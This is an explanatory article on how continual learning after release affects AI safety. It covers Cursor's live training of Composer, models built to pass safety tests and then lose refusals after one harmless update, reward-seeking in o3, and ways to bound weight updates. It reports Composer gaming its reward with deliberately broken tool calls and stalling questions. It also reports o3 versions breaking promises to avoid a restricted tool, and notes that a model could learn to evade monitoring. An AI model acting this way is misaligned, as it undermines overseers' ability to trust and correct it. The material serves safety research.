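$$W_{k+1} = W_k + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p_{W_k}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $k$ numbers the checkpoints, $N$ is the number of outputs and $\bar r$ is their average reward. The update makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. One reaction says little by itself, since a programmer may delete a perfectly good edit after a change of plan. Cursor therefore needs very large batches before it sees any progress.

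Cursor keeps the cycle to about five hours so that the feedback is about the model it is training. If Cursor trained today's checkpoint on reactions to last month's, it would often correct mistakes the model no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on old feedback would also make it easier to strengthen a habit beyond the point where it helps.

Before release, the new checkpoint has to pass Cursor's tests, including one called CursorBench. Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' sessions with coding agents and are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the widely used SWE-bench. Besides correctness, Cursor measures code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the user. These are good tests for a coding product, but they would probably detect a decline in programming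 skill sooner than a greater willingness to write malware.

In an A/B test, which compares groups of users who get different versions, live training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| **Edits that stay in the user's code** | +2.28% |
| **Dissatisfied follow-up messages** | −3.13% |
| **Waiting time** | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the length of the test, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge. The gains in user satisfaction are modest, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day may not need large ones. The first two measures are close to what the training tries to improve, so they are decent evidence that the loop works as intended but weaker evidence that the code is correct or secure, since programmers often keep code that contains a bug.

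### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. It happened at least twice in Composer's live training.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a negative reward. With invented numbers, suppose success earns 1, failure costs 1, and the model has a 30% chance of succeeding. Its average reward for trying is

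$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$$

while a broken call, which doesn't count, is worth 0. Cursor solved this by treating broken calls as failures, which makes trying the better choice again.

In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, so no single question would have looked wrong. But the reward didn't shift back toward favoring edits as they became rarer, and Composer's editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

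Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done will object. An example from Cursor gives this some support. Cursor reports that in simulated tasks for Composer 2.5, the model recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it. With no users to complain, staff needed monitoring tools to find out.

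The argument works best for failures that annoy people. A programmer notices an assistant that keeps asking questions, but may be happy with one that praises bad code or skips a security check to finish sooner. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had the same weakness because it used a reward based on users' approval. Jackson and colleagues make their claim only on the condition that the reward captures what users want, and both of Composer's tricks arose because the reward didn't.

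### The earlier Tab model

Cursor first used live training on Tab, which Cursor's *Composer* describes as its custom completion model. Tab suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Jackson and colleagues call live training "highly effective" for Tab.

Tab is easier to train on user feedback than Composer. A programmer can accept or ignore one of Tab's short suggestions within seconds, and the reaction clearly concerns that suggestion. Composer may read a dozen files, run several commands and edit hundreds of lines before the user responds, usually within an hour. If the user is unhappy, the reward doesn't show which step was at fault. Composer can also do more harm than Tab if it learns something bad, because it runs commands itself, while Tab only proposes text.

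Cursor expects agents to work for hours between user messages. It would then get less feedback, but each reaction would concern a finished piece of work, which may be easier to judge. Problems with a bad update would also take longer to show up in the feedback, so on a five-hour cycle Cursor could release several more checkpoints before seeing them.

### Rapid checkpoints and changing conversations

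Composer is a series of frozen models released in quick succession, so a programmer's complaint can affect only a later checkpoint. A session open during a release might start on one checkpoint and end on the next, but both have passed the tests.

Because each update produces a separate checkpoint, Cursor can compare the new checkpoint with the old one and refuse to release it, or restore the old one later. If users report a strange new behavior, engineers can look for the checkpoint where it began. Outside evaluators benefit less, because at one release every five hours, Cursor would release about 67 more checkpoints during a two-week evaluation.

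A model that updates during conversations has no such stopping point. With Tandon and colleagues' settings, a model updates about 128 times while reading 128,000 tokens. A million conversations of that length could produce 128 million different sets of weights, and nobody could test each set before the model used it.

Their model would still be easier to evaluate than that number suggests. Every conversation starts from the same weights $W_0$ and follows the same update rule, so the weights at any moment depend only on $W_0$ and the text so far. Testers can treat the starting weights and the rule together as one fixed system, run it on long texts with learning switched on, and measure how often it fails, just as they would with a frozen model. They still have to find realistic long conversations, which is difficult, but their results remain valid after the model updates its weights.

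If the developer instead saved the weights at the end of each conversation and used them to start the next one, the weights would depend on everything the system had ever read. One user's conversation could then alter the answers another user gets a minute later, with no test in between. Cursor prevents this by testing Composer's lasting changes before releasing them to everyone. Test-time training resets the weights after each text, so its untested changes affect nobody else.

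Replacing a model's weights in the middle of a task is already practical. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor can load new weights partway through an attempt, so a later version of the model may finish a solution that an earlier version started. This keeps the training data up to date, and no customer depends on the result.

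## What a weight update does to behavior tested before it

Cursor tests each new Composer checkpoint because the previous checkpoint's results are for different weights. A developer who updates a model every few hours may want to skip some of these tests. If the old model refused almost every harmful request, the new one will probably refuse them too after a single small update on harmless data, but no test of the old model's answers can guarantee it.

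### Identical answers, different weights

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove this mathematically. They begin with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of an input $x$ and an output $y$ that the model should never give in reply, such as a request for help building a bomb and a usable set of instructions. A model $f$ with weights $\theta$ is aligned before any update if

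$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every pair } (x, y) \text{ in } \mathcal{O}$$

The model then takes one training step on a dataset $V$. It is robust to $V$ if it stays aligned after a step of any size. This is a minimal requirement, since real training takes many steps.

Bakman and colleagues show that a model can be aligned before an update step without being robust to it. Under mild technical conditions, this is true for any forbidden pairs and any dataset, even one unrelated to those pairs. They also show that black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, can't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one, even with unlimited questions.

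The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and then by a matrix $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)$$

A second network that uses $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ gives the same output for every input because $A$ cancels out. But the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix, so $A$ still affects training, and the same example changes the two networks differently.

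This happens even when each matrix is a single number. If $W_1 = W_2 = 2$, the first model multiplies its input by 4. With $A = \tfrac14$, the second model has the weights 0.5 and 8 and also multiplies its input by 4. Suppose both models train for one step on an example where the input is 1 and the right answer is 3, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Both of the first model's weights fall to 1.8, so it now multiplies its input by 3.24, which is closer to the right answer. The second model's weights become −0.3 and 7.95, so it now multiplies its input by about −2.4.

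In a large network, $A$ contains many numbers, and Bakman and colleagues show how to choose them so that a training step on harmless data makes the network give a particular forbidden answer. The number of such answers that can be hidden in a network grows without limit as the number of spare parameters increases.

The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of test. A developer can apply the update to a copy and test the result, as Cursor does, or examine the weights. Methods that certify in advance how far the weights may safely move also use information that black-box tests don't provide.

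### One step on 32 harmless examples

Bakman and colleagues then built fragile versions of two real language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, trained to pass ordinary tests but misbehave after an update. The update was one training step on 32 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They also tried a step on Dolly, a similar collection, and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench and the percentage of correct answers to trivia questions, used as a test of honesty.

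| | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Llama, safe answers** | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| **Fragile Llama, safe answers** | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| **Ordinary Mistral, safe answers** | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| **Fragile Mistral, safe answers** | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |
| **Ordinary Llama, correct trivia** | 58.8 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
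| **Fragile Llama, correct trivia** | 54.9 | 6.2 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| **Ordinary Mistral, correct trivia** | 63.5 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| **Fragile Mistral, correct trivia** | 61.4 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 52.8 |

Before the update, the fragile models looked about as good as the ordinary ones, and fragile Mistral looked safer. A third test measured whether the models leaked facts about invented authors that they should have forgotten. Both fragile models scored 0 before the Alpaca step and 1, the maximum, after it.

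The ordinary models changed little. The largest drop in safety was Mistral's on AdvBench, and its scores on two other sets of harmful requests moved by less than three percentage points. The effect on the fragile models also depended on the kind of trigger, and the math problems had only a weak effect. At a tenth of the step size, the method failed to produce a model that passed the tests and then misbehaved.

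These results show that such models can exist, but Bakman and colleagues leave open whether normal training ever produces them. Milder versions might arise naturally, such as a model that becomes unsafe after many harmless updates instead of one.

The fragile language models also don't exactly match the construction in the proof, so a broad enough test might in principle reveal them. But whoever builds such a model can train it to pass any known benchmark. The danger is therefore clearest when an organization downloads a model from an untrusted source, tests it, and then lets it learn from its staff.

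### What ordinary fine-tuning can change

Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety even without tampering, and Bakman and colleagues cite several examples. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can erase a model's refusals, and that harmless fine-tuning can weaken them too. Guan and colleagues (2025) produced misaligned behavior by fine-tuning on unusual but harmless examples. Xie and colleagues (2025) found that as few as ten harmless examples can weaken safety if the model trains on them until it overfits, or fits them too closely.

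This doesn't contradict the stability of ordinary Llama and Mistral, because they took only one step, while a model that learns in service takes many. At one update every five hours, a developer would make about 1,750 updates a year. If each lowered the refusal rate by 0.02 percentage points (an invented figure), comparing consecutive checkpoints would almost certainly miss the change, but the rate would fall by 35 points over the year. Real updates wouldn't all lower the refusal rate unless the training data consistently rewarded the model for refusing less.

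Training can also affect behavior far from its subject. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behavior and then behaves badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described the effect in a 2026 *Nature* paper. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues summarize the evidence since then in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. For example, models that learned to write insecure code have gone on to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. One explanation is that the training strengthens a harmful character the model can already play, and this character influences its answers on every subject.

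A coding assistant that learns from its users could train on such data by accident. Programmers often accept code with security holes because it works. This code may not have the same effect as the deliberately bad examples in the experiments, since most of the assistant's other training data would be ordinary good work.

Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behavior in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on programming tasks.

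*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also mentions subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait. In the best-known demonstration, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on both models having started from the same, or nearly the same, weights. Copies of one released model start from the same weights, so training on each other's transcripts could pass on traits that no one would find by reading the transcripts.

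Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "propensity cross-contamination" for cases where changing one tendency changes another that seems unrelated. Their examples come from training that developers started deliberately, and they argue that gradual learning after release would give such effects more chances to appear. They imagine a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

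### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI found a harmless example of a spreading habit in its own products. ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward used to train this personality unintentionally favored metaphors with goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same task that didn't.

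OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, shortly after it released GPT-5.1. ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before, which didn't look especially alarming. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the Nerdy style produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. On average, a Nerdy response therefore used "goblin" about 78 times as often as a response in another style.

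The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. Those outputs mentioned goblins, so the fine-tuning made the model even more likely to mention them.

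OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, then removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to tell the model not to mention them in the instructions for Codex, the company's coding agent.

Each pass through this loop required a model release, but a system that kept training on its own conversations could repeat it several times a day. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to find, because anyone can search for the word. A word search wouldn't find a growing tendency to agree with users or leave out bad news, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to trace that tendency to one reward among many.

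### Traits that spread along with the reward

The goblins are an example of what Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call a hitchhiker trait. It spreads because it happens to be common in answers that earn a high reward, although the reward isn't meant to encourage it. They describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

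$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

For example, suppose 10% of answers mention a goblin and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. The share rises to 12%, and the covariance is 0.02. The formula doesn't depend on why those answers became more likely. They may have received more reward because they were livelier or more accurate, with goblin mentions increasing as a side effect.

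Soubki and colleagues first ran a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on answer quality. Traits became more common if they tended to appear in good answers and rarer if they tended to appear in bad ones. A trait that appeared in none of the answers couldn't spread.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer that was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. They rewarded the model only for correct answers. Over 100 updates, the equation closely predicted changes in how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model.

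For traits that people can judge from the text alone, the equation is true by definition, so the experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of answers. A developer could use these estimates to check an update before deploying it. But someone must first think of a trait and a way to score it, and before November 2025 OpenAI had little reason to measure how often its models mentioned goblins.

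### Learning to please the grader

Some traits could spread because they help a model earn rewards on almost any task, and reward-seeking may be one of them. A reward-seeking model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader will reward. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as an automatic test or another model. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one give the same answers, so testers can't tell them apart.

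Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on made-up documents, such as news articles, in which the grader likes a certain feature and the developer's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the measure as a simple difference:

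$$\text{grader gap} = r(\text{grader likes the feature}) - r(\text{grader likes the opposite})$$

where $r$ is how often each copy's output has the feature. If a model ignores the grader and follows the developer, the gap is negative.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

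The trend was similar, though weaker, for harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The late version also sided with the grader without any made-up documents. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, it answered 4.

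This evidence comes from one training run, which lacked the safety training that a released model would have had, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Long training on tasks with a grader therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and nobody yet knows which features of the training matter most.

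The variety of tasks may be one of them. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 rewarded attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded up to 500 times if there are two kinds, but only about 10 times if there are 100. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind, so it can be rewarded up to 1,000 times in both cases.

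*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduced a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

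A model that learns from all its users' work would train for a long time on many kinds of tasks, so these predictions are a reason for concern. Nobody has tested them on such a model. When Composer made broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, Cursor could fix that trick. If a model instead learned the general strategy of looking for such tricks, it would probably find another after each fix.

Testing after each update might not reveal the change. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may score well on alignment evaluations because it treats the evaluator as another grader. An update could therefore change why a model gives its answers without changing the answers themselves, and the change would affect its behavior only in situations it classified as ungraded.

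### The last-mover advantage

Developers currently finish a model's safety training before release, and its weights stay fixed afterward. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. If the model keeps learning after release, later training could overwrite what it learned in safety training.

During development, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behavior and add examples of good behavior. After release, the model's tasks come from customers, who choose them for other reasons. The post compares this to human jobs, where people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. Similarly, a model that learns on the job may develop the traits that help it score well there.

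Learning after release could also give a model dangerous knowledge that was left out of its training. Some developers filter subjects such as weapons out of the training data. The post cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who found that this is currently the strongest defense against people who fine-tune a model to be harmful. A frozen model can still learn about a filtered subject from its context, but only a limited amount. A model that updates its weights could keep learning about the subject for months.

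The developer could also filter what the model learns from. An attacker might get around this by supplying the material one piece at a time. Companies that offer fine-tuning can check a customer's whole dataset at once, but a filter on a live system checks each piece separately, and each may look harmless. Filtering is easier if the system saves what it learns as text, because a filter can then check the saved text. A model might also learn how its developer's monitoring works, which could help it avoid detection if it were misaligned.

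### Repeating the safety training

If later learning weakens safety training, a developer could repeat the training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical model that gets a small amount of character training every day before it returns to service. A developer who found a new kind of mistake could also immediately train the model to avoid it, which might work better than adding another line to the system prompt. But according to the post, a method that works well for teaching new skills won't necessarily work for alignment.

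The experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. In the main experiment, 5% of the training data rewarded good behavior across many subjects. It was mixed in with the rest, much as a developer might mix such data into every update. The resulting model beat its ordinary counterpart on 44 of 53 alignment-related evaluations and was significantly worse on only three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. However, OpenAI had chosen the other 95% of the data, whereas customers' work might actively reward bad behavior.

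Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model previously trained on the good examples kept higher alignment scores and lost less of its earlier performance. Good training can therefore offer some protection against later bad training, though the researchers say that isolating the cause will take more work. They didn't test whether repeating the good training afterward would repair the damage.

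Repetition also has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model to behave well may teach it only what graders reward in the training situations. They cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment training generalized significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders. More training of this kind could improve test results without making the model safer in other situations.

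A developer also has to know which behaviors to repair. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found that a model's score on one alignment evaluation was only weakly related to its score on another, with an average correlation of about 0.1. An update could therefore make a model less honest, for example, without lowering its score on a refusal test, and a developer who retrained only the failures found by that test would miss the problem.

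Knowledge is harder to remove from a model than behavior. Safety training can teach a model to go back to refusing questions about a weapon, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned about the weapon. Some developers try to delete such knowledge with further training. But Hu and colleagues (2025), cited by Bakman and colleagues, found that models recovered deleted knowledge after fine-tuning on related material. A deployed model might well come across such material again.

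Researchers could test repeated safety training by having two copies of a model learn from the same few months of customers' work. One copy would get all its safety training at the start, and the other would get the same total amount in daily portions. If the second copy behaved better in situations the safety training hadn't covered, including some with no sign of a grader, that would be good evidence that repetition works.

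## Setting limits on an update before it happens

Repeated safety training can only repair damage after an update. A developer could also limit the update in advance, so that the updated model can't lose a behavior that the old one showed in tests. The simplest limit caps how far each weight can move, but a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behavior.

### Many small changes

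Suppose a network adds up a million weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and an update moves every weight by 0.001. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 1. If every weight moves in the same direction, the total shifts by 1,000. Both updates stay within the same cap on weight changes. Training is more like the second case, because it moves each weight in whichever direction improves the output on the training data.

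*In-Cell Learning* shows that a model can fail even when all its weights are within set limits. The researchers confined the weights of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to narrow intervals around their released values. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. Moving the weights to random places within the intervals raised perplexity by only 6.8%. After another training run went badly wrong, the researchers moved every stray weight back to the edge of its interval. The resulting model had a perplexity of 3.2 million, compared with about 9 for the released model, and answered none of the test questions correctly.

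Large changes can also be harmless. The proof that tests can't certify updates uses a rescaling that can move weights a long way without changing any answer. A safety limit therefore has to be tied to a tested property, such as refusing a certain set of requests.

A limit only on changes to the weights can still help an auditor. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way for a developer to prove, without revealing the weights, that an update stayed within a declared limit. The limit can apply to the overall size of the change, the number of weights changed, or the rank of the change, as in a low-rank adapter. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, producing the proof took about six minutes and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. The paper notes that this constrains the weights, not the model's behavior, and recommends behavioral tests as well.

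### Regions of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, tie the limit to a tested property. They look for what they call a locally invariant domain, a connected region $T$ that contains the model's current weights and in which every possible set of weights $\theta'$ meets the requirement

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta$$

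Here $\phi$ scores the model's failure on an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tested task, and $\delta$ is the highest average failure the developer will accept. If $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\delta$ is 0.05, every model in the region answers at least 95% of the task correctly.

A region that contains only the current weights meets this definition but leaves no room for learning, so the researchers look for a large region. They mostly use a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each weight. To check a box, they calculate the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could take with any weights inside the box. They do this layer by layer and then assume the worst case for the final answer. An optimizer enlarges the box and shrinks it when the worst case breaks the requirement.

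The developer can then train the model on any data by any method. If training pushes a weight past one of its limits, the software resets the weight to that limit, a step called projection. Every combination of weights within the limits meets the requirement, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the training data.

### A case with two weights

Suppose a model gives each request a score of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and refuses the request if the score is above zero. If the weights are $(3, 1)$ and a harmful request has the inputs $(1, 2)$, the score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, so the model refuses.

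If each weight may move by at most $r$, the lowest possible score is

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - r\,(|x_1| + |x_2|)$$

With $r = 1$, this is 5 − 3 = 2, which happens at the weights $(2, 0)$. The model will therefore refuse this request after any permitted update. Suppose training on users' complaints would move the weights to $(0, -1)$, where the score is −2 and the model would comply. Projection moves the weights to $(2, 0)$ instead, so the score is 2 and the model still refuses.

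A second harmful request, with inputs $(1, -2)$, has not been certified. Its score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the original model refuses it too. But an update to the weights $(2, 2)$ is within the limits and lowers the score to −2. The model would then comply with the second request, although its refusal of the first is still guaranteed.

The developer could certify both requests. The lowest score for the second is $1 - 3r$, which is above zero only if $r$ is less than one third. Protecting the second request as well cuts the distance each weight may move by more than two thirds.

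Nobody can list every harmful request to a real chatbot, so a developer would have to certify an average over a sample. With $N$ independent examples, the guarantee for the whole task is weaker than the result for the sample by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 3.9 percentage points. If the worst model in the region refuses 95% of the sample, the developer can guarantee about 91%.

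An average can also hide a serious gap. A model that refuses 91% of harmful requests may never refuse one kind, if that kind makes up no more than 9% of the total. Like any test result, the guarantee also depends on the mix of requests staying the same.

### What the guarantee costs

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on small networks and on small parts of larger ones. The smallest network had two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one further layer. It learned to recognize handwritten digits two at a time. In the hardest version, it had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far without being told which pair a digit came from. It did about as well as networks trained with established methods for reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. With every method, accuracy fell as the networks learned more pairs.

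The guarantee severely limited new learning. In one set of runs, a network with a certified region for the first pair of digits reached only 20% accuracy on the second. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised this to 39%. When the researchers had a small sample of the second pair in advance, they could shape the region around the weights that pair would need, and accuracy reached 73%. These are averages over 15 runs that varied widely. They suggest that a developer who knows roughly what a model will learn next can get a guarantee with less loss of new learning. Developers have much less of this information when a model learns from whatever its users do.

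A series of updates makes the problem harder, because the weights have to stay in the overlap of all the earlier regions, and that overlap can only shrink. The developer can gain some room by calculating a new region around the latest weights, but this requires keeping data from the earlier tasks.

The method was also slower than ordinary training, taking 43 seconds instead of 16 for two digit tasks. Finding the region took 13 of those 43 seconds.

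The researchers also tested larger models but updated only a small part of each one. For image recognition, they trained a standard network, ResNet18, on one task and then updated only its final classifier. For hate speech, they trained a single layer to classify comments using numerical representations from five language models, then updated that layer on five other collections of comments. Accuracy on the new collections was sometimes slightly lower than it might have been, but the guaranteed accuracy on the original collection was often substantial. The language models never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could protect a chatbot that updates all its weights.

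The method overestimates the worst case, which is a serious obstacle to that. Suppose a hidden value lies between 1 and 3 and the next layer subtracts it from itself. The result is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only the limits allows anything from −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer and grow with the width of the network. In a deep network, the early layers may be effectively frozen because the calculation can't certify any useful change to them.

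### Learning inside the rounding gaps

*In-Cell Learning* protects the released file instead of a tested behavior. Companies often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. The file stores each weight's level number, which takes four bits, and one scale for each block of weights. If the levels are 0.1 apart, every original weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. A weight stored as 0.2 could therefore move to 0.23 when the model runs, and rounding it again would still give 0.2.

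The method writes new knowledge only into these gaps. The weights the model actually uses are

$$W = \hat W + M \odot \tanh(s\,BA)$$

where $\hat W$ contains the released weights, $M$ is the distance from each one to the nearer edge of its gap, $s$ is a constant, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Training changes only $B$ and $A$, two thin matrices like those in a low-rank adapter. The function tanh always gives a number between −1 and 1, so no weight can move farther than $M$, whatever the training data or learning rate. In the example, $M$ is about 0.05, and a tanh of 0.6 moves the weight by 0.03, from 0.2 to 0.23.

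The update is a separate file that takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models with around 30 billion parameters. Subtracting the update from the weights in use restores the released model exactly. Anyone with the released file can also re-round the weights in use and check that each one returns to its stored level. They need to check the scales too, because someone could change the model by substituting different scales without changing any stored level.

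The researchers ran this check after every update, on as many as 24 billion weights. In two long series of updates, only one weight out of 1.4 billion left its gap. In a model with eight billion parameters, 37,443 weights ended up outside their gaps because 16-bit numbers were too coarse to represent positions inside the narrowest ones. Freezing 272,192 of the model's weights solved the problem.

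### What the gaps can hold

The gaps can hold a lot of knowledge. The researchers collected 291 facts, including drug approvals, rocket launches and lottery results, and wrote them into nine compressed models. The models then correctly answered between 83% and 99% of 507 questions about these facts. One version of Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.6% to 95.7% and recalled all 99 lottery draws. Its chance of guessing any one draw was 1 in 292 million.

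The table shows the results for five of the models. The last three columns give the change in percentage points on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (science questions).

| | New facts recalled (%) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 94.3 | −6.8 | −2.8 | +1.3 |
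| **Qwen3-4B** | 96.9 | −6.1 | −5.4 | +2.9 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 96.3 | −7.1 | −2.3 | +7.0 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 96.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 | +7.6 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 98.8 | −4.1 | +0.9 | +2.3 |

The benchmark figures come from single runs, and the researchers can't explain the gains on science questions. Still, HellaSwag scores fell for every model, even though every weight stayed within its gap. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

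Later updates can also overwrite earlier ones. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B six sets of 500 invented facts, one after another. By the end, it had kept only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. When half the training material for each new set came from earlier sets, it kept 84.8%.

The room for learning shrinks as well, because each update starts from where the last one left the weights. In one series, the first update taught the model 50.9% of its 500 facts, and each update left about 82.5% of the previous room. If learning shrinks at the same rate, the total the model can ever learn is

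$$\frac{0.509 \times 500}{1 - 0.825} \approx 1{,}450 \text{ facts}$$

even if it forgets nothing. This is only a rough estimate, since learning didn't always fall in proportion to the room. In a control experiment where the room never shrank, the model still learned only half as much from the sixth set as from the first.

A developer can restore the room for updates by rounding the current weights to create a new file. When the researchers did this twice during a series on the eight-billion-parameter model, about a third of the stored levels changed each time. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set, but it learned less from new sets. In one run, it learned 76.1% of the first set and 37.6% of the sixth, while its HellaSwag score fell by 13.7 points. The newly rounded file is a new release, and the developer needs a saved copy to recover the original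 because subtracting later updates from the new file doesn't bring it back.

The researchers don't claim that tests of the released model apply to the updated one. They write, "A guarantee about the artifact is not a guarantee about the function." The rounding check doesn't test whether the facts in an update are true. They also point out that attackers have used the same gaps to make a model behave one way at full precision and another way after compression. Changes that fit within these gaps can therefore affect safety, so the updated model needs its own behavioral tests.

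### Removable adapters

An ordinary low-rank adapter also leaves the released file unchanged if the developer stores the adapter separately. In a comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, a separate adapter recalled 95.5% of the new facts and in-cell learning recalled 93.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. With both methods, perplexity on a test unrelated to the new facts rose from 28.7 to about 44. The simpler adapter is enough for a developer who only wants to be able to undo an update.

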